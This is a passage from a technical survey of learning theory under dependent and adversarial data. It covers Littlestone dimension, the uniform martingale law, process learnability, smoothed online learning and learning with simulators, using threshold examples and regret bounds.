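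*Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses* (Hanneke, 2022) allows any sequence of labels, provided that the inputs meet Condition 1 and the loss is a bounded metric. It gives a method whose long-run average loss is no higher than that of any fixed measurable function of the input. Stationary inputs meet Condition 1 even when they are not ergodic, so the method works for them too. The method weights functions from a countable list that can approximate every measurable function, and it restarts periodically, using more functions and a longer block of steps each time. For large enough n, its total loss over n steps exceeds that of the best of the first n^(1/4) functions by at most 19n^(3/4)·√(log n) plus a constant that depends on the path. The first term falls below 0.1 per step only after about 10¹² steps, and there is no bound on how long the method takes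 to include a good approximation.

Hanneke then asked whether a learner can handle arbitrary labels on every process with sublinear visits. *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2022) shows that the answer depends on the possible labels and the loss. For bounded losses, this is possible if a learner that ignores the inputs can come close to the best constant prediction within a fixed time, as it can for binary labels. In the remaining bounded cases, learning with arbitrary labels is possible exactly when the process satisfies Condition 1.

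In all these online results, the target may be any measurable function. Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, answered the corresponding questions for a learner who knows a class of binary rules that fits the labels.

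## Arbitrary processes and the Littlestone dimension

For stationary ergodic data, finite VC dimension is enough for ERM to approach the best rule in a countable class. It is not enough when the process can be arbitrary, even for threshold rules on the line, which have VC dimension 1.

Suppose a learner receives one input at a time and predicts each label before it is revealed. The first input is 1/2, and a fair coin decides its label. Label 1 means that the threshold is at most 1/2, and label 0 means that it is above 1/2. Each later input is the midpoint of the interval where the threshold can still lie, and another toss decides its label. Because the coin is fair, every learner makes 10 errors on average in 20 rounds. Yet the thresholds that make no errors fill an interval of length 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth.

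The failure comes from the order of the inputs. Suppose someone shuffles the same 20 labelled inputs, and the learner guesses only when the earlier labels don't determine the answer. The learner guesses at round t only if the new input is one of the two closest to the threshold among the first t inputs, which has probability at most 2/t. The expected number of errors is then at most about 3.1.

### Trees of inputs

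Online learning theory makes no assumption about how the examples arise. A learner's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. A class is *online learnable* if some learner, which may make random choices, has expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, at a rate that holds for every sequence of examples. In the midpoint example the expected regret is T/2. Since this is an average over the coin tosses, every learner has expected regret of at least T/2 on some fixed sequence of labels, so thresholds are not online learnable.

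The midpoint strategy follows a path down a binary tree. A *Littlestone tree* is a complete binary tree with an input at each node and a branch for each of its two labels. A class shatters the tree if, for every path from root to bottom, some rule in the class gives each input on the path the label of the branch taken. The *Littlestone dimension* of the class is the depth of the deepest tree it shatters, or infinity if it shatters trees of every depth. As Dawid and Tewari recount, Nick Littlestone defined it in 1988, and Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz later named it.

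For thresholds, consider a tree with 1/2 at the root, 1/4 and 3/4 below it, then 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and so on. The labels 1, 0, 0 lead from 1/2 to 1/4 to 3/8, and the threshold 0.45 fits all three. The thresholds that fit any path of n labels fill an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ, so every path has a threshold that fits it. The class therefore shatters such a tree at every depth, and its Littlestone dimension is infinite.

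The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension. If a class shatters the points x₁, …, x_d, it also shatters the tree that has x₁ at the root and xₜ at every node of level t.

If some rule in a class of finite Littlestone dimension L is always right, a learner can make at most L errors on any sequence. Before each prediction, the learner divides the rules that fit the labels so far into those that give the new input a 0 and those that give it a 1. It predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have the dimension of the undivided set, because joining their shattered trees below the new input would give a shattered tree one level deeper. Each error therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, and the dimension starts at no more than L and cannot fall below zero.

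The Littlestone dimension of thresholds depends on the precision of the data. If a river gauge can show only 1,023 different levels, thresholds produce 1,024 labellings of them and have dimension 10. The midpoint strategy runs out of new midpoints after ten rounds. With 10⁵⁰ possible levels, the dimension is only 166.

### The theorem for online learning

For binary labels and 0–1 loss, the following statements are equivalent:

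- the class is online learnable;
- its Littlestone dimension is finite;
- it satisfies the uniform martingale law of large numbers.

The *uniform martingale law* compares the labels that each rule gives along a path with what the past led one to expect. It requires that

E[ the largest value of |(1/T) · Σₜ (h(Xₜ) − E[h(Xₜ) | past])| over all rules h in the class ] → 0

at a rate that holds for every process. For independent draws from one distribution, the conditional expectation is just the probability that h gives label 1, so the law reduces to uniform convergence at a distribution-free rate.

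The law holds for a class exactly when it holds for the errors of the class's rules, and the midpoint example violates the law for errors. Each label is a fair coin flip, so given the past, every rule errs with probability 1/2 at each round. But some threshold makes no errors in the T rounds, so the gap between its average conditional error probability and its observed error rate is 1/2 for every T.

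If the Littlestone dimension is L, the best possible regret is of order √(L·T), up to logarithmic factors. ERM may not achieve it. For example, the class in which each rule gives label 1 to a single point on the line has Littlestone dimension 1. When some rule is always right, a learner errs at most once if it predicts 0 until it sees a label 1 and then uses the rule for that point. But as long as every label has been 0, ERM may pick the rule for a point that has not yet appeared. If that point is always the next input, again with label 0, ERM errs every time.

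### Learnability under general processes

Online learning measures a learner's actual errors on each sequence. Dawid and Tewari instead required low conditional risk on every random process. As before, rₜ(h) is the risk of rule h at step t, given the path before t. They defined this requirement in two ways.

A class is *process learnable* if some method picks a rule ĥ after seeing all T examples such that

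E[ (1/T) · Σₜ rₜ(ĥ) − the lowest value of (1/T) · Σₜ rₜ(h) over the class ] → 0,

at a rate that holds for every process. A class is *prequentially learnable* if the same holds when the learner picks a new rule ĥₜ₋₁ before each step t, using only earlier examples, and its risk at step t is rₜ(ĥₜ₋₁). The word "prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential".

Dawid and Tewari proved that each definition is equivalent to online learnability, and so to finite Littlestone dimension. When the dimension is finite, the uniform martingale law makes every rule's average loss close to its average conditional risk. ERM therefore works for process learnability by the "twice the gap" argument. It succeeds here but not in online learning because here the learner picks its rule after seeing the whole path. For prequential learnability, any online learner with low regret suffices. Since it picks each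 rule before the next example arrives, its losses equal its conditional risks on average. Conversely, a process may put all its probability on one sequence, and prequential learning then becomes online learning.

It is harder to show that process learnability fails when the Littlestone dimension is infinite. The proof needs a process in which one rule has conditional risk zero at every step but the past data do not identify that rule. The midpoint example with coin tosses does not work, because every rule has conditional risk 1/2 at each step, so all rules tie and any method succeeds.

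Every class of infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily large finite sets of rules that act like thresholds on some list of inputs, so Dawid and Tewari need only consider thresholds. They hide a threshold whose binary digits after the point are b₁, b₂, b₃, …, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, followed by a final 1. An input of depth ℓ has the digits b₁, …, b_ℓ followed by a 1, so it is the midpoint of the interval that remains after ℓ rounds of halving. A learner can read the first ℓ hidden digits from the input and the next one from its label.

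The depth starts at 0. At step t, it increases by 2^(T−t) if a fair coin lands heads and stays the same otherwise. With T = 3, the possible increases are 4, 2 and 1. If the tosses are tails, heads, tails, the depths are 0, 2 and 2, and the record contains only the digits b₁, b₂ and b₃. But the input at step 1 could equally well have had depth 4, in which case its label would have depended on b₅. The input at step 3 could have had depth 3, and its label would have depended on b₄.

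The same thing happens at every step where the toss is tails. The later increases add up to at most 2^(T−t) − 1, so the record never reaches the digit that decides the label of the deeper input. Any rule the learner picks therefore mislabels that input with probability 1/2. The conditional risk at step t gives the deeper input weight 1/2, and tails has probability 1/2, so the learner's expected risk at each step is at least 1/8. The hidden threshold has conditional risk zero, so the learner's expected excess risk is also at least 1/8, however long the record is.

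### Learning online under a given process

These impossibility results concern a learner who does not know the process. Suppose instead that the learner knows all T inputs in advance, in order, and that some rule in the class supplies the labels. By Sauer's lemma, the class produces at most m(T) labellings of the inputs. If the learner predicts by majority vote among the labellings that fit the labels seen so far, each error removes at least half of them. The learner therefore makes at most log₂ m(T) errors, which is of order d·log T for VC dimension d. For thresholds and 100,000 inputs, the bound is 16.

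Hanneke and Wang showed that knowing the distribution of the inputs is also enough. They assume that the labels are a fixed, nonrandom function of the inputs and that every finite stretch of labels fits some rule in the class. A process *admits* online learning for the class if some learner, possibly designed for that process, has an average error that tends to zero with probability one for every such labeling.

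Every class of finite VC dimension d can be learned online under every process. The learner works in blocks of 1, 2, 3, … inputs. At each step it considers the inputs from the current one to the end of the block, and counts how many subsets of them the remaining rules shatter. The counting argument in the proof of Sauer's lemma shows that, whatever the later inputs are, at least one of the two labels for the current input would at least halve this count. The learner predicts the label whose opposite is more likely to at least halve the count. Each error then does so with probability at least 1/2. Since the count starts at no more than about kᵈ in a block of k inputs, the expected number of errors in that block is of order d·log k.

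The midpoint example does not contradict this result, because its labels are not a fixed function of the inputs. Each label determines the next input. If a threshold fixed in advance labels the same random midpoints, the midpoints soon all fall on one side of it and the labels stop changing. A learner that repeats the last label then makes at most three errors in expectation.

The learner still has to know the process. For thresholds, Hanneke and Wang proved that every learner fails on some process. On a random path down the tree, each learner errs on half of the inputs on average, so it does badly on some path. That path, taken as a fixed sequence, is itself a process, and a learner designed for it succeeds.

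Their exact conditions use two kinds of infinite tree. An *infinite Littlestone tree* is a single tree of infinite depth in which every finite path fits some rule. A *VCL tree* has one point at the root, two at each node of the next level, three at each node of the level after that, and so on, with a branch for every labelling of a node's points. Every process admits online learning for a class exactly when the class has no infinite VCL tree. In that case, a single learner succeeds on all processes exactly when the class also has no infinite Littlestone tree.

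A class can have infinite Littlestone dimension without having an infinite Littlestone tree. One example is the earlier class whose rules are all subsets of single blocks of 1, 2, 3, … natural numbers. Its VC dimension is infinite, so its Littlestone dimension is too. But a learner can predict 0 until the first label 1 appears. All later 1s must lie in the same block, so the learner can then memorize labels and will make finitely many errors on any sequence. The class is still not online learnable in the usual sense, because the block can be arbitrarily large.

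A class with an infinite VCL tree can be learned online under a process only if some countable list of fixed functions contains good approximations to every possible labelling early enough in the list. For the class of all measurable functions, this condition reduces to Hanneke's sublinear visits condition.

The same conditions apply when the labels are arbitrary and the goal is low average regret. Hanneke and Wang compare the learner with each labelling function fixed in advance, rather than with the best one in hindsight. In the midpoint example, every threshold fixed in advance also errs about half the time, so the learner does no worse.

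### Smoothed inputs

A learner who doesn't know the process can still succeed if no input is too predictable. In *smoothed online learning*, an adversary chooses each input's distribution after seeing all the previous rounds, but may not concentrate it on a small set. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, call a distribution *σ-smooth* if it gives every set A a probability of at most U(A)/σ, where U is the uniform distribution. With σ = 1 every input is uniform, and smaller values give the adversary more freedom. The midpoint strategy puts all the probability on one point, so its distributions are not σ-smooth for any σ. With σ = 0.01 the adversary can draw each input uniformly from an interval of length 0.01 around the midpoint. After about seven rounds, however, the undecided interval is shorter than that, and inputs fall outside it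 more and more often.

According to *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022), Alexander Rakhlin and colleagues proposed smoothed adversaries in 2011 and proved regret bounds for linear thresholds, without giving an algorithm. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that for every class of VC dimension d some learner has expected regret of order

√(T·d·ln(T/(dσ))) + d·ln(T/(dσ)),

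up to smaller factors. The labels may be arbitrary. For d = 1, T = 100,000 and σ = 0.01, the expression is about 1,290, or 0.013 per round. Making σ a thousand times smaller raises it only to about 1,540. For some classes every learner has regret of at least order √(T·d·log(1/(σd))), so the dependence on σ is real but mild.

The proof places the dependent inputs inside a larger independent sample. Suppose the adversary has chosen a set S of probability σ and the next input is uniform on S. The proof draws k independent uniform points and picks the input at random from those that fall in S. If none does, it draws the input directly from S. The input then has the right distribution, and the k points are independent of everything before them. Other smooth distributions are mixtures of such uniform ones. Over T rounds, all the inputs lie among the kT uniform points with probability at least 1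 − T(1 − σ)ᵏ. For σ = 0.01 and 100,000 rounds, 1,604 points per round make this probability at least 99%.

The learner never draws these points. It picks a finite list of rules such that every rule in the class differs from some rule on the list only on a set of uniform probability at most ε. A list of (41/ε)ᵈ rules is enough. It then weights the listed rules by their past losses, as in the combined forecasts for ergodic sequences. The learner could still do badly if many inputs fall where a rule differs from its substitute on the list. But at least as many of the kT uniform points fall there, and since those points are independent, the classical theory bounds how many of them do, for all rules at once.

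Smoothness and mixing restrict a process in different ways. The slow two-state chain hardly mixes, but it is smooth because every distribution on two states is 1/2-smooth. On the rotating circle, the past determines the next position exactly, so the process is not smooth for any σ.

Any fixed *base measure* μ can replace the uniform distribution. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) states the resulting regret bound as √(T·d·log(T/σ)). The model then includes independent draws from any distribution, since these are 1-smooth relative to that distribution. But the learner must know μ to choose its list of rules. Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, gave the first learner whose regret grows more slowly than T for arbitrary labels when μ is unknown. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free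 Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, then achieved this with an algorithm that is efficient given a routine for ERM.

Other work studies which restrictions on the adversary are enough to make learning possible. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) lets the adversary choose each input's distribution from a given family. For classes of VC dimension 1, it gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the family for learning to be possible, and a single algorithm that works for every such family without being given the family. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (2026) uses a more general form of smoothness to study the families for which every class of finite VC dimension is learnable.

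### Processes the learner can simulate

Many dependent processes are not smooth, but people can often simulate them, as they do with weather. Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, let the inputs X₁, …, X_T follow any joint distribution and give the learner a simulator that produces independent sample paths from it. They assume the labels come from a function f* fixed before the inputs are drawn. Without this assumption, even a perfect simulator would not help. A learner that knows the exact distribution of the random midpoints still errs half the time if each label depends on where the next input will be.

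If f* belongs to a class of VC dimension d and the simulator is exact, the learner's expected regret with T simulated paths is of order d·log T, as for independent data. The learner takes N simulated inputs, each from a random time on a separate path, and lists every labelling of them that the class produces. It trains one candidate rule for each labelling, then weights the candidates by their past losses on the real path.

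One candidate was trained on the simulated inputs with the labels that f* gives them. The theory for independent data implies that this candidate differs from f* with probability of order d/N at a random time on a new path. Its expected number of errors on the real path is the sum of its error probabilities at the T times, even if the inputs depend on one another. This sum is of order dT/N, which is about d when N = T. Finding this candidate among the polynomially many others adds d·log T errors.

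With arbitrary labels, finite VC dimension is enough for learning from independent data but not from arbitrary processes, even with access to simulated paths. Voitovych and colleagues proved that for thresholds and any number N ≥ 2 of simulated paths, some process and some f* outside the class force a regret of at least T/8.

The construction divides the unit interval into N pieces and fixes one run of the midpoint game inside each. The process picks one of the N runs at random and presents its inputs. The function f* labels each piece by a threshold that fits the run inside it, so f* is not a threshold over the whole interval, but some threshold makes no errors on the run that occurs. The N simulated paths miss this run with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is at least 1/4. When they miss it, the learner has no information about the run's labels and makes T/2 errors in expectation.

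The learner can avoid this failure if the simulator also produces *conditional samples*, which continue the path seen so far. In the construction, the first input shows which piece was chosen, and one conditional sample then shows the rest of the run. Once the learner knows the inputs, it can use majority vote to make at most 10 errors in 1,023 rounds, compared with an expected 128 or more without conditional samples.

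In general, conditional samples from an exact simulator give a regret of order √(dT) for arbitrary f*, with an efficient algorithm if ERM is efficient. At each step the learner simulates several continuations of the path and gives their inputs random labels. It then runs ERM on the past examples, the current input and a continuation, once with the current label set to 0 and once with it set to 1. It predicts label 1 with probability

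1/2 + 1/2 · (average over continuations of: fewest errors with label 0 − fewest errors with label 1).

This guarantee also allows labels that depend on past inputs and on the learner's predictions, provided they do not affect future inputs.

Real simulators are inexact. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true process and the simulator, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they assign to the path. With conditional samples, the regret is of order √(dT(1 + D)). Without conditional samples, even when D = 0.1, a learner may need to draw a number of paths exponential in T to keep the regret below every power of T.

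A learner who knows only the type of process can build a simulator by averaging over the possible processes. For a linear system with an unknown matrix and known Gaussian noise, Voitovych and colleagues draw the matrix at random and run the system. If no eigenvalue of the unknown matrix exceeds 1 in absolute value, the regret for k-dimensional states is of order k^(3/2)√(dT), up to logarithms. This bound covers random walks and does not require the learner to estimate the matrix accurately.

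The same idea works for every process that some computer program can generate within a known polynomial time limit, if the labels come from a rule in the class. The simulator is a universal distribution, which gives every such process a share of its probability that is larger when a shorter program generates it. If the shortest program for the true process has K bits, an efficient learner has regret of order

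d·log T + d·2^(K + 2·log₂ K).

For a 100-bit program, the second term exceeds 10³⁴·d, so the guarantee has no practical value at any realistic T. If the learner may run in time exponential in T, this term drops to order d·K.
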